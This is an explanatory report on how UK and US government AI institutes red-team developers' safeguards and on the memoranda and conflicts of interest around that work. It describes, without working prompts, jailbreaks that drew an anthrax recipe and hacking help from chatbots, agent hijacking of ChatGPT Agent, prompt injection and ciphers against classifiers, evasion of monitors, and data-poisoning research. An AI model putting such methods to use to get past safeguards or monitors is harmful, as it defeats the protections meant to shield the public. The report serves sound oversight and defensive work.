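# Joint research and safeguard red-teaming between government AI institutes and AI developers

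## How government AI institutes both test developers and work with them

Government AI institutes are public bodies that study the most capable AI models and test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a company's network or make a biological weapon. The United Kingdom and the United States each set one up in 2023, and Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Singapore and others have formed similar bodies. The models belong to a small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The British and American institutes need a developer's consent to examine a model before its public release.

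Besides testing AI models, institute staff try to break developers' safeguards against misuse, tell them which attacks worked, suggest fixes, and write research papers with company scientists. People disagree about whether a public body can do all this for the firms it assesses and still assess them well. Some think this work gives the government rare expertise and makes widely used products safer. Others think it is a free service to very rich companies from the one body that ought to keep its distance from them.

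### The British and American bodies

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. Sunak announced the plan in October 2023 and created the institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Collaboration was part of the plan from the start. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, described a planned body that would test new types of AI and share information with private companies, among others, as part of joint safety research.

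The UK's AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) linked the new name to risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute is a directorate of DSIT and, according to its website, has over 100 technical staff, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

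The institute is publicly funded. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article of September 2026, reports that it received a government grant of £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The Chancellor promised a further £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package includes up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, not for the institute.

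The American counterpart has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order of President Biden, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's official page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre's tasks have hardly changed. It remains "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for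 testing and collaborative research, and it works through voluntary agreements.

The US centre, CAISI, is much smaller than the UK institute. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article from an AI policy news outlet, gives the UK institute almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The estimates differ mostly because Transformer counts a federal loan that the Associated Press leaves out. The Associated Press also found that in November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

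Neither body is a regulator. US law does not set out the centre's responsibilities, though a bill before the House of Representatives would do so. In Britain, a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. The minister's reply favoured regulating most AI systems "at the point of use" through existing regulators, and announced no new powers (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). So the institute cannot compel a company to share a model. It receives models before release under voluntary agreements (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*), and in September 2026 Anthropic refused to give it the Mythos 5.1 model (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

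### Four activities under one roof

The institutes' "testing" covers at least two kinds of work, though reports often treat it as one. Their collaboration with developers adds two more.

Capability tests measure what a model could do for a person if it cooperated fully. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024, describes the methods. Some tests are long sets of questions that software grades against experts' marking schemes. In others, the model works as an agent, acting step by step with software tools, and has to find a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a computer system. The slowest tests compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only internet search. A quick automated round takes a few days, and a full round with human experts takes several weeks. A model that refuses requests looks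 less capable than it is, so testers can break through the refusals themselves, or the developer can lend them a helpful-only model, a version without refusals that it gives only to trusted testers. Developers have supplied the US centre with versions that have reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

Ministers and security agencies are the main users of capability results, such as the finding that recent models can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The developer also uses these results to decide how much protection a model needs before release.

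In safeguard red-teaming, testers leave a model's protections on and try to defeat them. A New York Times reporter watched four members of the UK institute's staff ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it declined, they ran a program that sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The institute's red team also needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The developer is the first to use such a finding and can fix the weakness. The government learns how far it can rely on the company's protections. Outsiders often learn less, partly because a full account of a working attack would help attackers.

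Government institutes also co-author research with developers, and this work need not judge any product. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute announced a study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted material in a model's training text. The study suggested that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. This finding is useful to every developer and to academics.

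The fourth activity is advising developers on how to fix their safeguards. A red team that has spent days getting past a filter usually has ideas about how to fix it, and the developer's engineers want to hear them. The institute also gives general advice, and in October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need. Advising brings the institute closer to the product than the other three activities do, because its staff may later have to test a defence they helped design.

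### How a request passes through a safeguard system

A safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing a model. Developers layer several safeguards, which engineers call defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that when one layer fails, others can still prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff.

Suppose a man cleaning his bathroom asks a chatbot why he should never mix bleach with ammonia, an innocent question that involves poisonous gas. The account system would first turn him away if the company had banned him. Next, a filter, typically a smaller and cheaper model, scores his message for signs of a forbidden purpose. The score is low enough for the message to reach the main model. The developer has trained that model to refuse certain requests, but not this one, so it explains that the mixture gives off toxic fumes and that he should open a window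 if he has already made it. A second filter scores the answer as the model generates it, and would cut it short if it turned into instructions for producing gas in quantity. The man sees only the reply. Monitoring software may later review the conversation together with others from his account, because questions that look harmless individually can be harmful in combination. Staff can close an account based on what they find.

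Companies arrange safeguard layers differently, and some products lack a few of them, but all developers have to balance blocking misuse against refusing legitimate requests. A filter that blocked every mention of bleach would stop some poisoners, but it would also block people asking how to clean a bathroom. A fix that makes a system harder to break may only have made it refuse more, so a claim of improvement needs to include both how often attacks succeed and how often the system refuses harmless requests.

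A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request so that it gets past the layers that should stop it. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker has to develop it only once. Red teams care so much about universal jailbreaks because one that beats the whole system works on every layer it meets. If each of three layers missed one harmful request in ten, for example, and the misses were independent, one request in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would get past all three. But the misses are often related, because a disguise that fools the first filter may well fool the model behind it, so the true rate can be much higher.

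### Expertise or free quality assurance

Supporters of collaboration argue that governments need it to build expertise. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told the New York Times. If so, government needs staff who can test the models, and that skill is hard to acquire without using the models and talking to the people who build them. People who have it are also hard to hire. The UK institute pays at most £145,000 a year outside its senior leadership, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Its pitch to recruits includes priority access to the best models. Supporters also argue that the public benefits directly each time a developer fixes a flaw. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said of the companies, "They actually strengthen their system with us."

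One argument against this dual role is that developers have to test their safeguards anyway, so when civil servants find the weaknesses, taxpayers pay for part of a commercial product's quality assurance. A more serious concern is capture, in which a public body drifts towards serving the firms it ought to assess. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because an institute that depends on companies for access has a reason not to annoy them, and one that hires from them may come to see problems as they do. Some conflicts have a simple remedy. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined, but selling shares does not remove the institute's dependence on access.

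In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute claimed both roles. Among the benefits of outside evaluation, it listed independent verification of companies' claims, free of conflicts of interest, and the improvement of safety by "acting as a constructive partner" to developers. The post did not discuss whether the second role might weaken the first. It did say that the science was too young for evaluations to certify a system as safe. This makes a conflict between the roles somewhat less serious, since the institute has no official approval to grant too easily. But developers do cite the institute's tests in the documents they publish with new models, and a casual reader could take the citation for approval.

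Industry support for the institutes is weak evidence of what they achieve, because companies would ask for more funding whether the institutes made AI safer and more trusted or saved the companies money. OpenAI has asked US policymakers for more money for the American centre. The British trade association techUK asked for more funding for the UK institute before the 2026 Budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the £120 million "a welcome win".

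Both readings can be true because they concern different effects of the same work. If a red team finds a flaw and the developer adopts its proposed fix, users are safer, the developer has saved what a private security firm would have charged, and the team has learned a technique that it will try on the next company's model. But when the same team later tests the new defence, it has a small stake in finding that it works. The disagreement is about the size of these effects, which depends on whether the developer would have found the flaw without help and whether the institute would publish a result that the developer disliked. The answers may also differ by activity, because a team that only measures capabilities has no fixes of its own to defend.

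Several kinds of evidence bear on those two questions, and each has a blind spot.

| Evidence | What it could settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written agreements | What each side promised, and who controls publication | Whether they kept to it |
| Accounts by testers and companies | Which flaws testers found and what developers say they changed | Whether the accounts are complete, since both sides gain from a success story |
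| Measurements of safeguards over time | Whether breaking them has become harder | How much of the change the institutes caused |
| Co-authored papers | What became public knowledge, and who supplied the data, models and labour | Whether co-authors judge each other more gently elsewhere |
| Conduct after unwelcome findings or lost access | Whether an institute publishes bad news, and what happens to it afterwards | How much bad news stays private |
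| Budgets and prices | Who pays, and what a company would otherwise have spent | The value of harm that never happened |
| Experience in auditing, US federal laboratories, aviation, nuclear power and Singapore | Whether helping a firm has bent the judgement of its assessors, and which rules limited the damage | How far the lesson carries over to AI |

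## What the written agreements promise each side

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together that is not meant to be enforced in court. Between February 2025 and June 2026, the UK government signed memoranda or announced partnerships involving the AI Security Institute (AISI) with six AI companies: Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, ElevenLabs and Microsoft. Most are mainly about economic growth and public services, with a paragraph or two on security research.

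### Security research inside wider deals

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025. It begins with a plan to explore how AI tools could help citizens find government information and services online. One paragraph concerns the institute, which will continue its research with Anthropic on AI capabilities, security risks and ways to reduce those risks. The rest covers scientific research, supply chains, start-ups and Anthropic's data on how people use AI in the economy. The UK government announced the deal in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that gave the institute its new name, and described the deal's purpose as helping to "grow the economy".

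The commercial part is larger in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025). The department and OpenAI planned to look for uses of OpenAI's models across government, in areas such as justice, defence and education, and to explore a role for the company in AI Growth Zones, where the government makes it easier to build data centres. The last section says OpenAI "may" expand its existing partnership with the institute through a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards. OpenAI was also to enlarge its London office, according to CNA's *OpenAI and UK sign new AI agreement to boost security, infrastructure*. A month earlier, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) had placed possible research with the institute between a section on talent and one on defence.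 Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells mostly to businesses.

Liz Kendall, who succeeded Kyle as technology secretary, agreed the broadest of these deals in December 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) covers public services, scientific discovery and security, and contains the most definite promise of access to models.

Two companies made agreements that covered only research. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, gave the government access to its voice models in February 2026 for a three-year programme of experiments. The researchers want to know whether people can tell they are talking to a machine, and whether knowing it changes what they are willing to disclose. ElevenLabs announced the partnership a week after it launched a product for governments, and its announcement quotes Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister,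 calling the work "a vote of confidence in the UK's AI leadership". In June the company signed a wider agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), which added public services and skills.

The other company was Microsoft, in May 2026. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists research on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers the same programme and an American one, and says the company expects "safer, more secure products for our customers" as a result. Neither announcement mentions sales to the British government or investment in Britain.

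| Company and date | Security research | Use in public services | Investment or infrastructure | Duration | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued research with the institute on capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them | AI tools for finding government information and services | Supply chains, future infrastructure, support for start-ups | None given | Voluntary, not binding |
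| Cohere, June 2025 | Possible research on societal resilience, model risks and safeguards | AI tools across departments; separate section on defence | Jobs, skills and fellowships | None given | Voluntary, not binding |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Possible information-sharing programme, safety research and safeguards work | Models across government, including justice, defence and education | Data centres, possible role in AI Growth Zones | None given | Voluntary, not binding |
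| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Information exchange, joint research, "priority technical access" to models | Possible "Gemini for Government"; a Gemini version for England's curriculum | Automated laboratories | 36 months | Voluntary, not binding |
| ElevenLabs, February 2026 | Voice models for experiments on human listeners | None announced | None announced | Three years | Not announced |
| Microsoft, May 2026 | Methods for testing capabilities and safeguards; societal resilience | None announced | None announced | Not announced | Not announced |
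| ElevenLabs, June 2026 | Deeper version of the February programme | Accessible and multilingual online services | Continued investment in UK staff and operations | None given | Voluntary, not binding |

Ministers sign these documents for the state. Kyle signed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and, according to OpenAI (2025), with Sam Altman. Kendall signed with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Narayan, then a junior minister, signed the wider ElevenLabs agreement. The institute's leaders signed none of the four. That is normal for a unit inside a department, but it means the minister who committed the institute to a partnership was also trying to attract the partner's money.

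The memoranda with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no promise that the institute will test the companies' models. Their security clauses cover research, information and safeguards, and from these texts alone the institute would appear to be a research partner. Its role as a tester is based on other arrangements. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) mentions agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models.

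The security clauses are also vague, and their lack of legal force does not fully explain why. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities* (2026), which gives the institute no role, is just as unenforceable but far more detailed. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, plans to provide at least 60 student placements and up to 8,000 hours of staff volunteering over four years. A joint steering committee reviews part of the work every quarter, each side appoints a liaison officer, and the two will write joint progress reports. The security clauses have no comparable targets, reviews or reports. DSIT could have written, in the same non-binding language, that the institute should receive major models two weeks before release. It may have left such details out because companies guard their release plans, but without them the public cannot check whether the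 security promises are kept.

### The Google DeepMind conflict clause

The Google DeepMind memorandum sets out its terms more carefully than the other agreements with model developers. The party on the company's side is Google LLC, the parent business, and the plan for public services also involves Google Cloud, which sells computing to governments. Google is therefore promising models to the institute while hoping to sell products to the institute's colleagues in government.

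Google DeepMind will give the institute "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. The memorandum does not define the phrase, which could mean that the institute gets a model before the public does, gets more queries than an ordinary customer, or can use a helpful-only version. Another section offers British scientists "priority access" to the company's scientific tools, so "priority" does not by itself imply access for checking the company's claims.

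The general terms address only one kind of conflict of interest, the kind that arises in government procurement. Taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind in any competition for government contracts, and the parties do not intend to do anything that could create "an organisational conflict of interest in relation to any future procurements". The clause protects rival suppliers and public money. An organisational conflict typically arises when a supplier's other work for the customer gives it an unfair advantage. For instance, a company that helps a department write its requirements should not then bid to meet them.

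Suppose a department is about to buy a version of Gemini, Google's family of models, and in the same month the institute's red team gets hacking advice out of it. Under the clause, Google should get no preference in the purchase. But the memorandum has no clause about conflicts in evaluation, so it doesn't settle whether the institute should warn the department, whether Google can ask for a delay before publication, or whether researchers who have just written a paper with Google DeepMind staff may judge the fix.

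The omission may have an innocent explanation. The memorandum leaves other binding agreements untouched, and one of those could contain rules on confidentiality and publication. The institute and Google DeepMind also have a separate research memorandum. Government lawyers have good reason to think about procurement conflicts, because a losing bidder can take a public buyer to court, while nobody is likely to sue over a lenient evaluation. The clause shows that the two sides thought procurement conflicts worth mentioning in public, but it doesn't prove that the institute lacks rules of its own.

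The agreements with Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI do not mention conflicts of interest, though they make clear that they do not prejudge future purchases. Elsewhere, the British debate has focused on individuals, as with Hogarth's shares in Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), how Matt Clifford could work for Anthropic and still chair ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Stepping out of a meeting can resolve a personal conflict, but not one that comes from the duties of an office, because the next person to hold the office will have the same duties.

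### Whether bundling weakens the tester

When OpenAI signed its memorandum, Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators who depend on a company's tools may be more inclined to favour it in policy decisions. The institute is not a regulator, but a similar pressure could reach it through its minister. In 2025 DSIT, which housed the institute, wanted data centres, growing start-ups and more AI in public services. A damaging report on a company's model could embarrass a minister who had just praised the company and hoped it would build in Britain. Even if the minister suppressed nothing, managers who depend on the same department for their budget might soften a summary, wait until the company had fixed the flaw, or choose a less awkward subject for the next study, and they could sincerely believe that each decision was right on its merits.

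Public criticism of the OpenAI deal mostly concerned its lack of detail and the use of public data. In Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*, Onwurah called the agreement "very thin on detail" and asked for assurances about public data. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove warned that government data would be very valuable to OpenAI. The department replied that the partnership gave the company no access to government datasets. This answered the concern about data but left open how the deal might affect the institute's independence.

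In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, the department that signed these memoranda. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Support for new industries went to an enlarged business department.

That puts only a little distance between the institute and the officials who court investors. Narayan, who now attends Cabinet, holds his post in both departments. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the two departments also share control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce at the same time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung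 appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce is supposed to drive AI strategy and use AI for growth. Her appointment may give security more weight in that work, or it may bring the institute closer to the growth agenda.

The government teams now alongside the institute want civil servants to use more AI, which is different from wanting investment. A buyer suffers if a product is unsafe, so it benefits from an honest test before a purchase, though it may be less keen to hear about flaws afterwards. Moving the institute closer to the government's AI buyers could make its work more useful, if the institute can report its findings before they buy.

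The best argument for bundling is that a wider relationship may lead to deeper access. Since access is voluntary, a company with several reasons to stay on good terms with the government is more likely to cooperate. The Google DeepMind agreement, the widest of the deals, gives this argument some support, because some of its firmest language concerns the institute. The company "will deepen" its work with the institute and provide access, whereas it only "may offer" engineers to government departments and will "explore" a Gemini product for them.

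The other cases weaken the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the institute before they signed their memoranda, and ElevenLabs provided its voice models four months before its wider agreement. Microsoft agreed to research on testing, and the announcements included no commercial terms. So a company does not need a growth deal to cooperate with the institute, though such a deal could still make the company more generous.

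Putting commercial terms and research in separate documents would not separate the interests either. Greenberg's *UK Gov and Microsoft Sign 5-year AI and Cloud Deal* reports that Microsoft has a five-year agreement to supply software and cloud services to British public bodies. If commercial ties make a government reluctant to publish bad news, these could have that effect whether or not the same document covers the institute's research. Separate documents would make the promises easier to follow, but protecting the tester would take rules about who decides on publication and who may judge a repair.

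Other countries besides Britain combine commercial goals with the work of their AI institutes. In April 2026 the Australian Government signed a memorandum with Microsoft that covers investment in cloud computing and work with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, a technology agreement, includes both the promotion of AI exports and closer cooperation between the two governments' institutes. In its own memorandum with Britain, Google DeepMind pledged to support that agreement.

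Two sets of records would help to show whether wider agreements improve the institute's access to models or make it a weaker tester. The first is a log of how many days before release the institute received each model, and whether the company lent it a helpful-only version. If wider agreements improve access, models should arrive earlier and with fewer restrictions after the signing. The second is a list of what the institute found and what it published about each company. If wider agreements make the institute a weaker tester, its reports on companies that sign them should become rarer, later or milder, compared with its reports on companies that do not.

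Both effects could occur together, in which case the institute would know more about the models and tell the public less. Outsiders cannot make the comparison now. The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. Even with full records, comparing six companies whose models differ greatly in how dangerous they are would give only a rough answer.

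### Intent and conduct

A memorandum records what two sides were willing to announce when they signed, but on the commercial side of the OpenAI deal, what they did afterwards was very different. The department had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum after more than seven months, according to a freedom of information reply described in UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). OpenAI also pulled out of a data-centre campus planned with Nscale, a British cloud company, and blamed regulation and energy costs. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that Narayan disputed that British rules and electricity prices were prohibitive.

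Officials can also use a company's products without a trial under a memorandum. In OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI*, Altman said that civil servants were already using ChatGPT to improve public services. The memorandum was therefore a poor guide to what would happen, since its planned projects did not take place and civil servants used ChatGPT without them.

This matters for the bundling argument because a minister has less to protect if the promised investment never arrives. But a minister still hoping for a data centre may be more careful not to offend the company than one who already has it. The texts cannot show which of these happened, or whether anyone at the institute ever changed a report with a company's investment in mind.

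The agreements are also a poor guide to whether the institute will get the models it needs. Anthropic promised continued research but did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. The institute did get Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, and The Indian Express reported in October that tests were under way. That is consistent with Google DeepMind's promise of priority access, though the company might have provided the model anyway. When asked whether access would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was. He said he was confident because of "the conversations we've had", and did not cite a memorandum.

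## What testers and companies report from safeguard red-teaming

Most public information about how the institutes attack a company's safeguards, and what happens afterwards, comes from the companies. The memoranda do not cover either topic. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the UK institute and the US centre. OpenAI has since described further rounds of this work in its system cards, the documents that developers publish with new models to report on tests and safeguards.

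The companies chose which pieces of work to describe, much as doctors prefer to write up patients who recovered. Their accounts can therefore show that safeguard red-teaming is able to work, and sometimes how, but not how often it works. Each piece of work follows roughly the same cycle. The developer gives access, the testers probe the safeguards and report what they find, the developer makes repairs, and the testers try again. The companies disclose least about this retesting, the step that shows whether a repair worked.

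### The UK institute and OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025 the UK institute began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI was building to stop people from using its models for biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the work continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5.

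OpenAI gave the testers five kinds of access that the public does not have. They received prototypes of safeguards, which they could attack before any customer relied on them, as well as helpful-only models and the company's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. They could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitors, the reasoning that a monitoring model writes out before it decides whether to flag something. This let them see why a monitor had missed an attack. Finally, OpenAI switched off some protections during the tests, including the system that bans accounts, so that the testers could attack one layer at a time without losing their accounts whenever they were flagged.

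A team with experience in AI red-teaming and biosecurity then looked for universal jailbreaks, by hand and with automated tools. When the team reported a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and the team attacked it again. They met about once a week, and OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration so the testers could follow up a result.

The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, engineers changed the product, corrected how the system enforced OpenAI's policy, and gave the filters (classifiers) extra training. OpenAI also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring had improved.

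Some of the product changes closed gaps that let harmful material enter or leave without passing through any filter. A team that only sends questions to the model alone cannot find these gaps, because they come from how the company has connected the product's parts. OpenAI said the tests of the complete product were especially useful.

OpenAI reports that, in the institute's view, the safeguards as a whole became substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers still found a universal jailbreak that beat every layer, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms while developing it. OpenAI's monitoring would therefore probably detect a criminal who tried the same thing, and the company would eventually ban the account.

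That kind of progress is believable, but OpenAI gives no figures for it, such as how many alarms the testers set off or how many hours the last attacks took. It also doesn't say whether the repaired filters blocked more harmless questions about biology. The point about bans is partly a prediction, because OpenAI had turned its banning system off and the tests could not show how quickly it would have stopped a real attacker.

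### The US centre and ChatGPT Agent

In the biological work, the user is the possible attacker, but when an agent logs in to websites for its user, the user may be the victim. In July 2025, the US centre, which had already tested the capabilities of OpenAI's models, began to look for this second kind of problem in ChatGPT Agent.

Early access helped the centre's team understand how the product's parts fitted together. The team later attacked the released version and found two previously unreported vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to.

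At first the centre thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that redirect the agent. The complete attack worked about half the time, which is serious because an attacker can target many people and needs to succeed with only some of them. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

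The centre reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. No other 2025 account describes such a definite repair. OpenAI does not say whether the centre retried its attack on the repaired product, or whether anyone else had already exploited the flaws. Customers were using the product during the testing, so some were probably exposed for a time.

The case is a good argument for giving testers time. If the centre had stopped after its first look, it would have recorded two bugs of no practical importance. Finding the attack also required people who understood ordinary computer security and people who knew how to manipulate AI models, and OpenAI gives that combination much of the credit. OpenAI might still have found the attack without the centre, since a private security firm can hire both kinds of specialist.

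### Both institutes and Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks is a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a few consultations with the two institutes grew into continuing access. Both institutes tested several early versions of the filters, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models were released, and kept finding weaknesses afterwards. Anthropic does not specify which institute found which weakness.

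Anthropic gave testers access similar to what OpenAI gave. It supplied prototypes and a range of configurations, from a model with no safeguards to one with all of them, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. They could judge how harmful a jailbroken answer was by comparing it with the unrestricted answer of a helpful-only model. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, the weaknesses it already knew about and detailed lists of forbidden requests.

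The testers could also see the score that the filters gave each message, so when an attempt failed, they could tell whether their last change had brought it closer to success. An ordinary attacker would learn only that the attempt had failed. At the busiest times, the institutes and the company were in daily contact.

Anthropic describes five classes of weakness. Prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions to change a model's behaviour, got past early filters, and Anthropic patched the flaws. Ciphers and other disguises also worked, so the company improved its detection of them. Some universal jailbreaks exploited blind spots specific to Anthropic's defences, so the company made more targeted changes. The testers built software that gradually turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published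 its account.

The remaining weakness had larger consequences. The testers developed a universal jailbreak that hid harmful conversations from the standard detection methods. Anthropic decided to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness behind the jailbreak, instead of just training its filters to recognise that one attack.

Patching is quicker, and it is usually enough when the flaw is an isolated mistake. But if the flaw comes from how the layers divide the work, an attacker can get through again by varying the method slightly. A redesign can block those variations too, though it takes more work and may introduce new flaws. Anthropic's decision to redesign is the best evidence in the 2025 accounts that government testers changed how a company builds its defences, but Anthropic does not report how the new design performed when the institutes attacked it.

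The institutes also commented on what evidence Anthropic should have for its safety claims, and on its plans for monitoring models and responding to emergencies. Such advice can be as valuable as a list of flaws, but it also means the institutes may later judge evidence they helped the company plan, which auditors would call a self-review threat.

### Unfinished repairs in the 2026 system cards

In 2026 OpenAI's accounts became shorter and less flattering. The UK institute's tests now focused on cyberattacks, because models had become much better at them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, gives more detail on the jailbreak that took the institute's red team six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided for the test, including those the model had to carry out over many steps.

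OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation. The updates may well have blocked the jailbreak, but the public has only the company's judgement that they did. According to The Decoder, the institute's own findings on GPT-5.5 included both the jailbreak and the failed check, so readers do not have to rely on OpenAI alone for those two facts.

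In the same card, OpenAI reports that its final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. This is consistent with the institute's result, because a system can block every attack in one collection and still be vulnerable to attacks outside it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes several rounds of attack and repair. The institute again had the monitors' chain of thought and the exact wording of the policy, and it could see immediately how the filters had labelled a message. In every round so far, it had found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. These jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them.

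Some jailbreaks are less dangerous than they look because they confuse the model and make its answers worse. The ones reported here appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. They would also save an attacker a lot of work. OpenAI estimates that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, and needing a new jailbreak for each one would make the attack slow and expensive.

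By the time of release, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. By contrast, OpenAI states that four private red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month and that it dealt with all of their findings before the launch.

The GPT-5.6 case also offers some evidence on whether developers would find these flaws without government help. OpenAI had run an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, equivalent to about 80 years on a single chip. The best attack it found had an 83 per cent success rate on a set of hacking tasks when nothing blocked it. OpenAI's first version of the safeguards reduced this to 10 per cent, and further repairs reduced it to zero.

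Meanwhile, the institute kept finding universal jailbreaks that worked, which suggests that its testers found weaknesses OpenAI's largest automated effort had missed. But OpenAI does not date the institute's rounds of testing, so some may have come before the repairs, and private testers may have found the same weaknesses. The institute probably contributed something OpenAI would not have had by launch day, but the card does not prove that only the institute could have provided it.

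OpenAI released a far more capable model in September. The jailbreak-testing section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes work by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and by four private red-teaming organisations, but not by any government institute. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's demanding criteria, which required an attack to get forbidden help from the model without making it noticeably worse at the task. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company took measures against them.

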